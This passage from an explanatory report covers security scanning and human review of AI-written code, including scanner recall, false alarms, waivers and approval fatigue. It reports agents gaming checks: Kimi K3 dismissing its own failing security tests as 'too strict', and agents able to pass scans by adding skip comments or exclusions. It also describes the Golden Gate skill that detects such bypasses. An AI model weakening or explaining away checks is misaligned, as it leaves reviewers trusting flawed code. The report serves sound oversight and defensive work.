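| What did she examine? | Every changed line of the refund rule; the new test with four requests of €75; one split refund, entered by hand on the test system | Fischer, in her own words |
| What did she accept without checking? | The other automated tests and the security scan, both of which passed on this version | Fischer, with links to the results |
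| Which agent acted? | Copilot's cloud agent wrote the change in two sessions at the request of the engineer Tom Brandt; no agent drafted or submitted the review | Session logs for the code; Fischer's statement for the review |
| Where is the record? | In storage run by the platform team, where nobody can alter or delete an entry for three years; the session logs are next to it, with their digests | Storage system |

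A program can fill in most of this from GitHub and the session logs. Fischer has to write two entries herself, on what she examined and what she took on trust, which might take her two minutes. That time is well spent on code that pays out money, but not on a spelling correction on the help pages.

Fischer's entry on what she examined is the hardest to verify. Chung and Hassan point out that GitHub's history contains the same event for a careful review as for one that took 30 seconds. Writing "Reviewed thoroughly" would not help an auditor tell them apart. But Fischer's entry mentions a refund she entered by hand in the test system, which has its own log, so an auditor can look for the refund there.

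The record also helps the shop's own engineers. If a customer later finds another way around the limit, by splitting a purchase into two orders and claiming €100 on each, the engineers can see that Fischer tested four requests, all on one order.

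## What do security scans catch, and who may overrule them?

In the sample record, the senior payments engineer Lena Fischer accepted the security scan without checking it. That was reasonable, because the scan looks for known kinds of flaws so that she doesn't have to. How much she can rely on it depends on which scans ran, how many flaws they miss, and whether someone dismissed a finding before she looked.

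### Five kinds of scan

"Security scan" is a loose name for several programs that examine different things. The online shop could run all five of these on the refund change and make each a required check.

| Scan | What it examines | A flaw it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | The shop's own code, without running it | Text from a search box goes straight into a database query, so an attacker can type in commands | Flaws that match none of its rules |
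| Dependency check | Names and versions of outside packages | An invoice package has a published vulnerability | Vulnerabilities that nobody has published |
| Secret detection | Text that looks like a password or key | Someone pasted the payment provider's key into a test file | A password that looks like an ordinary word |
| Infrastructure check | Files that describe servers, networks and storage | Anyone on the internet can open the folder of invoices | Settings that someone changed by hand |
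| Test of the running program | Responses to hostile input | A product page runs a script that a customer typed into a review | Pages that the test never reaches |

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a static analyser follows data from a source, where an outsider's input enters the program, to a sink, a sensitive operation such as a database query. The analyser's rules list the functions that count as sources and sinks. These rules usually cover popular frameworks but not the functions a company has written itself. When the researchers gave GitHub's analyser CodeQL a list of each project's own functions for reserving and releasing memory, it found 28 of 50 known memory leaks, compared with 3 without the list. A company can therefore catch much more by giving its scanner a list of the functions it has written.

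Such a list wouldn't help catch a flaw in the business rule. Suppose the refund code pays back the list price. A customer who bought an €80 coat for €60 with a discount code then gets €80 back. The database query is safe, the packages are up to date, the code contains no keys, the servers are properly configured, and the running program withstands every attack in the test. None of the five scans has a rule that a refund can't exceed the payment. An AI reviewer might question the code, but only if it also reads how discounts work and infers the rule.

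### How often AI-written code is vulnerable

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and asked six coding agents to write it again. They removed code at three scales, from single functions to whole source trees, for a total of 450 tasks. The instructions described what the code should do but didn't mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

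Depending on the agent, the code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. But even the best agent, running Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack in only 25.1% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked in 89.1% of tasks but both worked and resisted the attack in only 24.7%, so more than seven in ten of its working solutions were vulnerable.

In one task, an agent running Kimi K3 rebuilt a service that imports data archives. It wrote 207 lines of code and tested them with 33 checks of its own. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read uploaded files with a standard function that lets the file's author choose which program objects to create. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version of that function.

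The agents did best on memory errors, where 34.3% of attempts were both working and secure. They did worst, at 0.7%, where the code had to withhold information that the instructions never mentioned. A one-sentence reminder to write secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's overall result from 24.7% to 46.2%, but hardly improved its results on tasks that required withholding information. Whoever gives an agent its task should therefore specify who may see which data.

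These rates do not apply to everyday changes, because the researchers chose places where a serious mistake had already happened and, for most of the tasks, favoured the harder cases. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 files in public GitHub repositories that they attributed to AI tools. Even in Python, the language with the highest rate, only 12.1% of files contained a detectable weakness. That figure is probably too low, because it leaves out weaknesses their method could not detect.

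Veracode, which sells tools for checking code, tests models without giving them any security guidance. For its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), it tested 11 new models across 80 tasks. According to *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the code passed Veracode's security tests 56% of the time on average across more than 100 models, almost unchanged from the previous year. In the latest round, the pass rate was 63% for Python and only 30% for Java. Veracode tested the models on their own, whereas an agent can also read the surrounding code and run tests.

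Veracode gives no rate for people doing the same tasks. *Our new report* (2025), from CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, compared 470 open-source pull requests and found an average of 10.83 issues in the AI-co-authored ones and 6.45 in the others. It also says security issues were "up to 2.74×" higher, but that figure is for the worst category. TechRadar's *AI-generated code contains more bugs and errors than human output* gives a ratio of 1.57 for security as a whole.

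CodeRabbit counted a pull request as human-written if it showed no sign of AI, and acknowledges that it may have mislabeled some. The error could be large, since about two-thirds of the agents' pull requests at Bashi AI had no marker. If AI-written code really has more flaws, mislabeling would make the gap between AI and human code look smaller than it is. But people may use AI for different kinds of work, which could explain part of the gap.

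### How many flaws the scanners find

A scanner's recall is the share of real flaws it finds. Published figures for rule-based scanners range from zero to over 80%, and much of the difference comes from which flaws the scanners were tested on.

Li and colleagues used known flaws from real C, C++ and Java projects. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) used published flaws in software that runs AI agents on a person's own machine. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tested scanners on AI-written samples, 39% of which were vulnerable. Tal, Liu and three colleagues used 20 web applications in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026). All five researchers work for Snyk, which sells one of the scanners they tested. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and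 colleagues, 2026) gave AI reviewers real changes that had introduced a flaw.

| Study | Flaws to find | Recall of rule-based scanners | Recall of AI-based scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 155 in Java projects | CodeQL 14%, SpotBugs 15%, Semgrep 7% of the types it covers | Claude Code 82%, Codex 64% |
| *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* | 217 in agent software | Semgrep Pro 22%, CodeQL 14%, both together 31% | – |
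| *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* | Vulnerable AI-written samples | Semgrep 54%, CodeQL 34% | – |
| Tal and colleagues (vendor) | 108 in web applications | Snyk Code 82% | Claude Code with Opus 5, 79% |
| Yang and colleagues | 265 in code changes | – | Eight models, 33% to 78% |

Snyk's scanner may well be better than the others, but its test was also easier for static analysis. Every flaw followed a path from source to sink, and the set combined flaws from demonstration applications with ones that Snyk's researchers had planted. The flaws in Li and colleagues' study often depended on a project's own functions. A company would learn more by testing a scanner on past flaws in its own code than by trusting either number.

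In tests by Tal and colleagues, Snyk Code found 89 of the 108 flaws and Claude Code found 85, but together they found 101. Claude Code caught flaws Snyk Code missed that ran across several files or let people do things they had no permission to do. It missed some flaws because the instructions for its built-in security review exclude or restrict three types. Without those instructions, the same model found 16 of 20 such flaws instead of 9. Snyk Code scanned all 20 applications in 8 minutes, while the comparable AI configurations took between 2.4 and 8.9 hours. It would make sense to run the rule-based scan on every change and add the AI review where a flaw would do serious damage.

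Yang and colleagues' test comes closest to what happens at a merge gate. Each AI reviewer received a change, its description and the full repository, and had to explain what was wrong. Even combined, the eight models missed 23 of the 265 flaws. Compared with the same model alone, Anthropic's specialized security tool raised recall by 7.7 points, while OpenAI's lowered it by 8.3. Another AI model graded the explanations, though a second grader agreed with 97% of its verdicts.

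In 68% of the misses, the reviewer reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. An engineer who carefully checks the explanation, finds it wrong and dismisses the report still lets the flaw through. It is worth reading the surrounding function before dismissing such a report.

A company also can't assume that an agent good at finding flaws will avoid writing them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that the two abilities are unrelated.

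Scanners also report flaws that don't exist. Li and colleagues ran their tools on 24 active projects and estimated the share of alarms that were false. For C and C++ code, it was 86% for CodeQL, 74% for Claude Code and 9% for Codex. For Java, the figures were 77%, 82% and 32%. Codex's lower rates are based on only 22 alarms per language. Codex also judged which alarms were false, though people who checked a sample agreed with 94% of its labels.

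On one multimedia project, CodeQL raised 6,345 alarms about a single type of flaw. Most arose because the project's programmers routinely don't check for an empty result from functions that never return one, so the missing checks CodeQL flagged were not dangerous.

### Judging 125 alarms

Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes and 50 of them have a serious flaw. Its scan catches 60% of the flawed changes and flags 10% of the clean ones.

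| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaw | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No serious flaw | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 125 alarms (24%) are real. The scanner wrongly flags only one clean change in ten, but clean changes outnumber flawed ones by 19 to 1, so it produces more false alarms than real ones.

The share is almost the same at the Chinese technology company Tencent. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 433 alarms from Tencent's advertising software, and 105 of them were real. They had excluded many false alarms because the records were incomplete, and with those included, more than 90% were false. Five employees said in interviews that examining an alarm takes about 10 minutes. If the developer considers it false, a second person spends another 10 minutes checking.

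At that pace, examining the 125 alarms once takes 21 hours and confirming the 95 false ones takes another 16, so finding 30 flaws takes nearly a full working week. Any five alarms in a row have about a one-in-four chance of all being false. An engineer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right about three times out of four, which probably makes doing so tempting when time is short. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), false alarms are a main reason why developers ignore static analysers or stop using them. If a tired engineer wrongly dismisses 6 of the 30 real alarms, 26 flawed changes go through instead of 20, and the scan has in effect caught fewer than half of the flaws.

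A clean result is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Of the 875 changes without an alarm, 20 (2.3%) have a serious flaw, compared with 5% of all changes before the scan. For a reviewer like Fischer, a passed scan of this quality roughly halves the risk that a change has a serious flaw.

If the company tunes the scanner to flag only 2% of clean changes, the false alarms fall from 95 to 19 and 61% of alarms are real. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% instead finds ten more flaws but lifts the share of real alarms only to 30%. The share also depends on how many changes are flawed. If programmers improve until only 10 changes in 1,000 are flawed, the original scanner raises 6 real alarms and 99 false ones, which gives people less reason to believe its alarms.

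AI can sort the alarms before a person sees them. In Du and colleagues' tests, a method that combined static analysis with Claude Opus 4 removed 94% of the false alarms and kept 88% of the real ones. In the example, this would leave about 6 false alarms and 26 real ones. The engineer would need less than a day instead of a week to check them, but four more flaws would go through without anyone seeing the alarms. The study covered only three types of bug, such as division by zero, so the rates may differ for security flaws. A company that sorts alarms this way should have a person examine a sample of the discarded ones.

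### From alarm to waiver

Most scanners rate each finding, typically as low, medium, high or critical. The company decides how severe a finding must be to block a merge, and less severe findings appear as warnings. It might block only high and critical findings that the change itself introduces. Otherwise, an engineer correcting a spelling mistake would have to fix a flaw that has been there for years.

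Severity shouldn't be the only test for whether a finding blocks a change. People will soon learn to click past a rule that is wrong three times out of four, so it may work better as a warning. A payment key in the code should always block the change. Wondrasek (2026) also recommends in *Governing AI-Generated Code in a Compressed Engineering Team* that a person look for possible attacks whenever AI-written code handles logins, payments, secrets or untrusted input, whatever the scans report. This makes sense for the shop because scans would miss the refund that exceeded the payment, whatever the threshold.

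Someone then has to examine each blocking finding, a step known as triage. If the flaw is real, the author fixes it, but if the change can't wait for the repair, the company needs a waiver. If the flaw isn't real, the company dismisses the finding and records why. The company should record dismissals and waivers separately, because a dismissal is a factual claim that another engineer can check, whereas a waiver is a decision to accept a known risk. A company that files both under "dismissed" soon loses track of the flaws it has accepted.

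Suppose the dependency check finds a high-severity vulnerability in the shop's invoice package. An attacker who gets the package to open a specially prepared PDF can run commands on the server. The package's developers have not released a repair. The shop uses the package only to create invoices, never to open files from outside, so it grants a waiver:

- Finding: this vulnerability, in this version of the package, in the invoice service only
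- Reason: the service opens no files from outside, and an automated test confirms that it rejects uploads
- Owner: Tom Brandt, who checks every Monday for a repaired version
- Granted by: the head of payments, on the advice of a security engineer
- Expiry: 12 December 2026, after 30 days

On 13 December, the gate blocks changes to the invoice service again until Brandt updates the package or the head of payments grants a new waiver. The waiver expires because the reason for it may stop being true. In January, for example, a colleague might let customers upload receipts and have the same package open them. If the waiver were permanent, nobody would be reminded that the shop had considered the package safe only because customers couldn't upload files. In an emergency, the shop could grant a 24-hour waiver with a shorter explanation.

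### Who should decide

A security engineer can judge whether a finding is false, and so can a colleague who knows the code and took no part in the change. If the risk is real, accepting it is a business decision that belongs to whoever answers for the damage. In the shop, this is the head of payments, who would have to explain stolen customer data. A security engineer should advise on the waiver but shouldn't have to accept a risk for a service that someone else runs. In a company of three, the same person may judge findings and accept risks, as long as that person didn't write the change.

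A change's author should be able to propose dismissing an alarm, because the author often knows best why it is wrong. But the author also wants the change to ship, and after three false alarms it is easy to assume the fourth is false too. Tencent's second check exists for this reason. It takes 10 minutes, and only when somebody wants to call an alarm false. It is hardly worth the time for low-severity warnings that wouldn't block the change anyway.

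The author's agent is no more independent than the author. Wu and colleagues' security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each model and found that when Kimi K3's own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes left the problem unfixed, with justifications such as "the test is too strict". A dismissal from that agent would have contained the same argument, probably in confident, well-organized prose. An agent can collect the evidence for a dismissal, but the decision should come from an account the agent can't use. AI reviewers that approve changes raise the same problem on a larger scale.

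An agent may be able to pass a scan without dismissing any findings, because many scanners skip lines marked with a certain comment and files on an exclusion list. An agent that adds such a comment in effect grants itself a waiver with no owner, reason or expiry date.

### Golden Gate at MuleSoft

Salesforce has an automated check for such edits in Golden Gate, an AI system that examines every pull request in the enrolled code repositories of MuleSoft, a Salesforce business whose software connects companies' systems. Cazalet, a senior vice-president whose teams work on Golden Gate, describes it in *How MuleSoft Is Raising the Trust Bar for AI-Generated Code*. Golden Gate treats all changes alike, whether a person or an AI system wrote them.

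The system consists of separate checks called skills. Each looks for one kind of risk in the files where that risk can occur. The "enforcement-bypass" skill looks for changes that weaken other checks, such as by switching off a security rule, letting the pipeline continue after a failed test or excluding files from static analysis. In 30 days, it ran on more than 2,200 pull requests and reported 369 findings, three of which developers rejected as inaccurate.

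A new skill is only advisory at first. It can block merges only after passing a trial on pull requests that MuleSoft has already merged. The team runs the skill at least three times on the same set and counts only findings that appear in most of the runs, because an AI model can give different answers to the same question. The trial must cover at least five repositories, people or tools independent of the skill must audit a sample of the findings, and 95% of the repeated findings must be correct. One skill, meant to flag changes with wide effects, reached only 45% because it kept treating routine maintenance as a risk to the whole system, and it was never released to developers.

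The scan in the worked example falls far short of this standard. If it still caught 30 of the 50 flaws but 95% of its alarms were correct, it would raise one or two false alarms instead of 95, and an engineer could take every alarm seriously.

Salesforce reports that Golden Gate's skills ran about 77,000 times on more than 14,000 pull requests in 30 days, and that developers rejected fewer than 0.5% of the findings as false. This low rejection rate is impressive if developers examined the findings, but they may have ignored some without rejecting them. The trial measures how many findings are correct but not how many flaws the skill misses. Counting only repeated findings increases the misses, since a real flaw that the model detects in one run out of three doesn't count. Cazalet doesn't report recall or how many merges Golden Gate blocked.

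Developers and repository owners can override a skill if it malfunctions, so that one faulty check can't stop the whole organization from releasing software. Cazalet does not say how often they do this, whether they must give a reason, or whether the author of a change can override a finding against it. If the author can, the 95% standard protects developers from false alarms but doesn't stop them from overriding valid findings against their own changes.

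## How carefully do people review AI-written code and agents' actions?

None of the shop's five scans has a rule against refunding more than the customer paid, so that fault gets through unless a person notices it. It is hard to find out how often people notice such faults. In a large experiment, people who were asked to approve a coding agent's commands missed most of the dangerous ones. For AI-written code, there are surveys and review records, but apparently no experiment that gives a dependable detection rate.

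### Careful with code, less careful with commands

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They recruited participants in August and September 2026 through social media posts, referrals and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants could receive $6. The researchers rejected 380 of the 583 submissions. They had designed the survey to take at least 20 minutes, and 251 of the rejected submissions took less than 13. Others failed attention checks or repeated earlier answers. Nearly two-thirds of the 203 respondents lived in the US, and the researchers do not claim that the results hold for all developers.

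About half of the respondents (105 of 202) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. But 61% of these careful reviewers said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, and a difference that small could easily be chance. A company therefore can't assume that an engineer who reads code closely also reads an agent's requests closely.

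The 61% includes anyone who approves at least one of seven types of action this way. The share of respondents for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for going online or using connected tools. Quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar, harmless action, but it is harder to defend for reading passwords.

Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard about and how many requests they approved. Emailing all engineers about the PocketOS deletion would probably do little to change how they answer prompts.

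Many respondents also had doubts about their code reviews. Sixty-nine percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code, 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Half agreed that they sometimes approved agents' code without fully understanding it, because rewriting it would take too long. People rarely exaggerate this kind of admission, so the true share may be higher.

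The survey respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* sound stricter. Of them, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written pull request if they were still uncertain about it, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so their results don't contradict each other. But a reviewer can sincerely hold the stricter standard and still approve code they only half understand when they're busy.

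### Most agents' pull requests have no recorded review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from coding agents in public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks). It also compared agents' and people's pull requests in projects that had both.

| | Agents' pull requests, all projects | Agents' pull requests, shared projects | People's pull requests, shared projects |
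|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Some visible human review | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the full sample, a person visibly took part in reviewing fewer than one in six pull requests, and about 41% of those with any recorded review. In the shared projects, people took part about equally often regardless of who wrote the code, so much of the low overall rate is probably due to the kinds of projects in which people use agents.

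The content of human comments differed more. In the shared projects, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. A reviewer may give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or without opening a single file. The researchers could not reliably separate detailed criticism from remarks like "looks good to me", so they put both in one category, which contained most of the other human comments.

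A maintainer may also read a change and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues counted such cases as unreviewed because GitHub's records do not distinguish them from changes that nobody read. They also do not report how many of the unreviewed pull requests were merged, which matters because an abandoned pull request needs no review.

When people do review AI-written code, they seem to work at least as hard on it as on human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more demanding or that the code needed more correction.

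### One dangerous command among dozens

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in a test environment and knew they were in a study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused to approve it.

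Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain all of this decline, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and may have been less careful from the start.

The testers were not working on their own code. An engineer with access to a live payments system has more to lose and may well be more careful. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to try harder than usual. The result is a reason for concern about permission prompts in general, but 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of the rate among a particular company's engineers.

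Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the experiment, because the article promotes auto mode, in which an automated check allows actions it considers safe and blocks risky ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so a person clicking through prompts after auto mode would have stopped very few more. However, a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and the article doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode wrongly blocked in this test.

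The company still recommends that people review an agent's actions when a mistake in production would be serious. That is sensible, but the experiment suggests that these reviews need to involve more than a prompt with two buttons.

People do refuse when they can judge what the agent proposes. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most commands are probably harmless, so the 97% doesn't by itself prove carelessness. Plans are easier to judge because they describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and users know what they wanted. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

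A command can be much harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports of agents harming files and finds that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation step, but it runs whatever the agent has put in that file.

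### What experienced users do instead

Many users eventually stop answering prompts one by one. According to Anthropic's usage data from February 2026, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. By the summer, according to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer.

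Experienced users interrupt the agent in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, according to the Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's analysis. Experienced users seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, which may be a better use of their attention than approving every step.

Interrupting works well when an agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, but it would not have saved PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds. A user who switches from approving actions to watching the agent therefore still needs a block on the few actions that can't be undone.

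### Habituation and automation bias

Habituation means that people respond less to something as it repeats without consequences. After 200 harmless prompts, a person pays less attention to the next one, even if it is different. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". The effect long predates coding agents. Wu and colleagues cite 2015 brain-imaging research by Anderson and colleagues on how people stop noticing repeated computer warnings, and how varying the warnings' appearance reduces the problem.

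Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system produces instead of checking it, can affect even an attentive reviewer. An engineer who first reads the agent's summary of the refund change will look for the new limit of 100 in the code and find it, but may never check what the program compares it with.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how such an error can spread through a review process that uses several AI systems. One system might link a change to the wrong problem report, and the change's author might accept the link without checking. The next system could then write a misleading summary, and another could pick reviewers with the wrong expertise. The paper presents this as a risk and does not measure how often it happens.

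Some experimental evidence suggests that AI output directs where people look. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who worked with AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. *Plausible Is Not Enough* cites an older experiment with 47 participants, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure.

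*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on habituation in code review. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later part. Most of the reviews that didn't approve a pull request were comments without a verdict. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines, with the average falling from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their experience to 0.79 in the last. Over the same months, approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell.

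Either habituation or better code could explain this pattern. The agents received updates during the study, and reviewers have less to say about a pull request with fewer faults. Yu and colleagues argue that the fall in comments points to declining effort, but acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. Settling the question would require checking whether reviewers let more faults through in later approvals.

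### Lessons from browsers and cockpits

Results from other fields apply best when the tasks are nearly the same. Browser warnings and agents' permission prompts both interrupt people who want to keep working, and what they flag is usually harmless. People who habituate to one would probably habituate to the other, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that they do.

Research on people who supervise automated systems, such as aircraft autopilots, is relevant to engineers supervising agents. Wu and colleagues cite findings that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks. An engineer running three agents is in that position. Wu and colleagues also cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the less often a system fails, the less practice people get at catching its remaining failures. Reviewers may therefore get worse at catching agents' mistakes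 if agents improve.

Code review differs from the tasks in the cockpit and browser studies. A pilot may have seconds to respond to a fault, whereas a reviewer has time to reread the code, run it, or ask a colleague. Faults in code are also much more common than autopilot failures, so reviewers get more practice at finding them. The general tendencies in those studies probably apply to code review, but their error rates are weak evidence of how many faults a code reviewer will miss.

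### The missing experiment

Researchers could measure how well people review AI-written code by giving reviewers code with known faults and counting how many they find. Several recent experiments come close to this design.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. Three contained two to four planted bugs. The fourth was AI-generated but had no planted bugs. The researchers measured reviewers' opinions of the code and its author, and the number of comments, but not how many bugs people found. Some participants left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began to require at least one.

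The experiment is more informative about how labels affect people's ratings of code. Each piece of code carried a randomly assigned note saying whether its author had used AI and whether they were a junior or a very senior engineer. The AI note made no detectable difference, perhaps because almost all participants used AI themselves or because some overlooked the note. But participants rated the same code as better written, more readable and more secure when the note said a very senior engineer had written it.

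The effect was small, but it matters for companies whose agents work through a senior person's account, as Bashi AI's did, because reviewers may be more lenient with code submitted under that person's name. Giving agents their own accounts would remove that advantage and make the records clearer.

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to decide whether to accept proposed code revisions, some of which were wrong. According to the summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, labelling a revision as AI-written or human-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complex. This is good evidence that complexity makes reviews worse. It is less useful for estimating how often reviewers catch errors in agents' work, because the developers judged single revisions, whereas an agent's pull request may change a dozen files.

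None of these experiments adequately measures how often reviewers catch faults. In a better experiment, reviewers would check agents' pull requests to a system they already work on, some with planted faults and some without, without knowing what the experiment measures. Until someone does this, a company that claims its human reviewers catch most faults in AI-written code has little evidence beyond its own records.

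### Good grades at review, more incidents afterwards

In New Relic's 2026 survey, technology leaders rated AI-generated code above their own engineers' code, according to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*. They praised its clean structure and consistent style, and said it had few obvious bugs. But they also reported more production incidents over the past year, and a large majority of the organizations had at least one production failure in the past six months that they linked to AI code.

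Both could be true, because tidy code can still fail when two customers act at the same moment or an outside service responds slowly. A reviewer who reads only the code is unlikely to spot such problems. However, New Relic sells monitoring software, so it benefits if companies believe that faults appear only after release. The article gives no sample size, and incidents may have increased because the companies released more changes.

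Most teams in the survey said they often released AI-generated code without checking it line by line. The good grades may have contributed to this, since people have less reason to examine code they already consider excellent. Many of the faults may therefore have reached customers because nobody looked for them, so the survey also doesn't establish that careful review failed.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, found less cause for alarm. In the seven days after a pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository if the pull request was labelled as AI-written. But authors were also more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which suggests they were simply busier. After the researchers allowed for this, the difference fell to 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Their method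 couldn't connect a fix to the change that caused the fault, and it missed faults that a colleague repaired or that surfaced months later.

### Checking a change against past orders

A reviewer who suspects that the code, tests and summary all share one mistake needs information from another source. For the refund rule, the shop could run the old and new code on a copy of 10,000 past orders with refunds.

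The reviewer first writes down which results should change. The old rule paid automatically if an order's refund requests totalled €50 or less, and the new limit is €100, so the change should affect only orders whose requests total more than €50 and up to €100. Suppose there are 640 of these, but the new code automatically pays 652 orders that the old code did not. The 12 unexpected orders all have several small requests that add up to more than €100, so the reviewer finds the split-refund fault without having to notice it in the code.

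The reviewer has to make the prediction before seeing the result, because 652 looks reasonable to someone with no other number in mind. The data must also come from a source the agent could not edit or select. Even then, the comparison finds only faults that past orders trigger, so the reviewer should add a few unusual cases by hand.

Reviewers can also check code against written business rules. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes tests of AI reviewers on code that is wrong only according to such a rule, such as an insurance calculation that assumes every year has 365 days. Depending on the fault, anywhere from none to all of the AI reviews caught it. For a faulty interest-rate calculation, all five reviews raised a concern unrelated to the fault and declared the code correct. The tests did not include people, but a human reviewer who doesn't know the insurer's rule has the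 same problem.

### Smaller changes, fewer prompts

Singh and colleagues' result supports smaller, simpler changes. If an agent raises the refund limit and also reorganizes the payments code, the reviewer has to find one changed comparison among hundreds of moved lines. If the agent split the work into two pull requests, the reviewer could concentrate on the new limit in one and check that the reorganized code behaves as before in the other.

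But dividing work into more pieces also requires more approvals, and reviewers could start paying less attention to each one. The shop should divide a change where each part raises a separate question for the reviewer, not at every 50 lines. The merge queue can then test the parts together.

A software team should reduce the number of approval prompts for agents' actions, for example by restricting what an agent's account can do so that most of its commands need no approval. The remaining prompts should describe each command's effect as well as the command itself. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show old and new lines side by side, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. They suggest giving people a similar preview of an action's effects, but whether this improves decisions is untested.

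### What "Approve" should mean

One engineer may click "Approve" after running the code, another after reading it, and a third because the tests passed and the author is reliable. All three may believe they have done what the company expects. A colleague who sees the approval may then skip a check that nobody has done.

The shop could define the minimum for each kind of change:

- For text on the help pages, the approver has read the new text and it is correct.
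- For ordinary code, the approver can explain what the change does and has read the tests.
- For code that pays out money, the approver has also tried at least one case that the author and the agent did not supply.

An engineer who can't meet the minimum should leave a comment and let someone else approve. The minimum also gives reviewers a respectable reason to refuse, because they can withhold approval by saying "I can't explain how this handles split orders" without proving that anything is wrong. *Plausible Is Not Enough* recommends experiments on whether clear statements of ownership and human-checked tests improve approval decisions, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

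A company can test its own reviewers the way Anthropic tested its participants. It could tell its engineers that some pull requests will contain planted faults, without saying which, and have a colleague who knows about each fault make sure it never merges. If reviewers catch six out of ten, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The company would learn more from the four faults they missed, especially if all four were in tidy-looking code that passed its tests.

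## Can reviewers keep up with the volume of changes?

A reviewer who catches six of ten planted faults with 20 minutes per pull request may catch fewer with 10 minutes. Coding agents can multiply the number of changes much faster than a company can train senior engineers, so how well the veto works depends on reviewers' time as much as on permissions and settings.

### Thirty reviews a day

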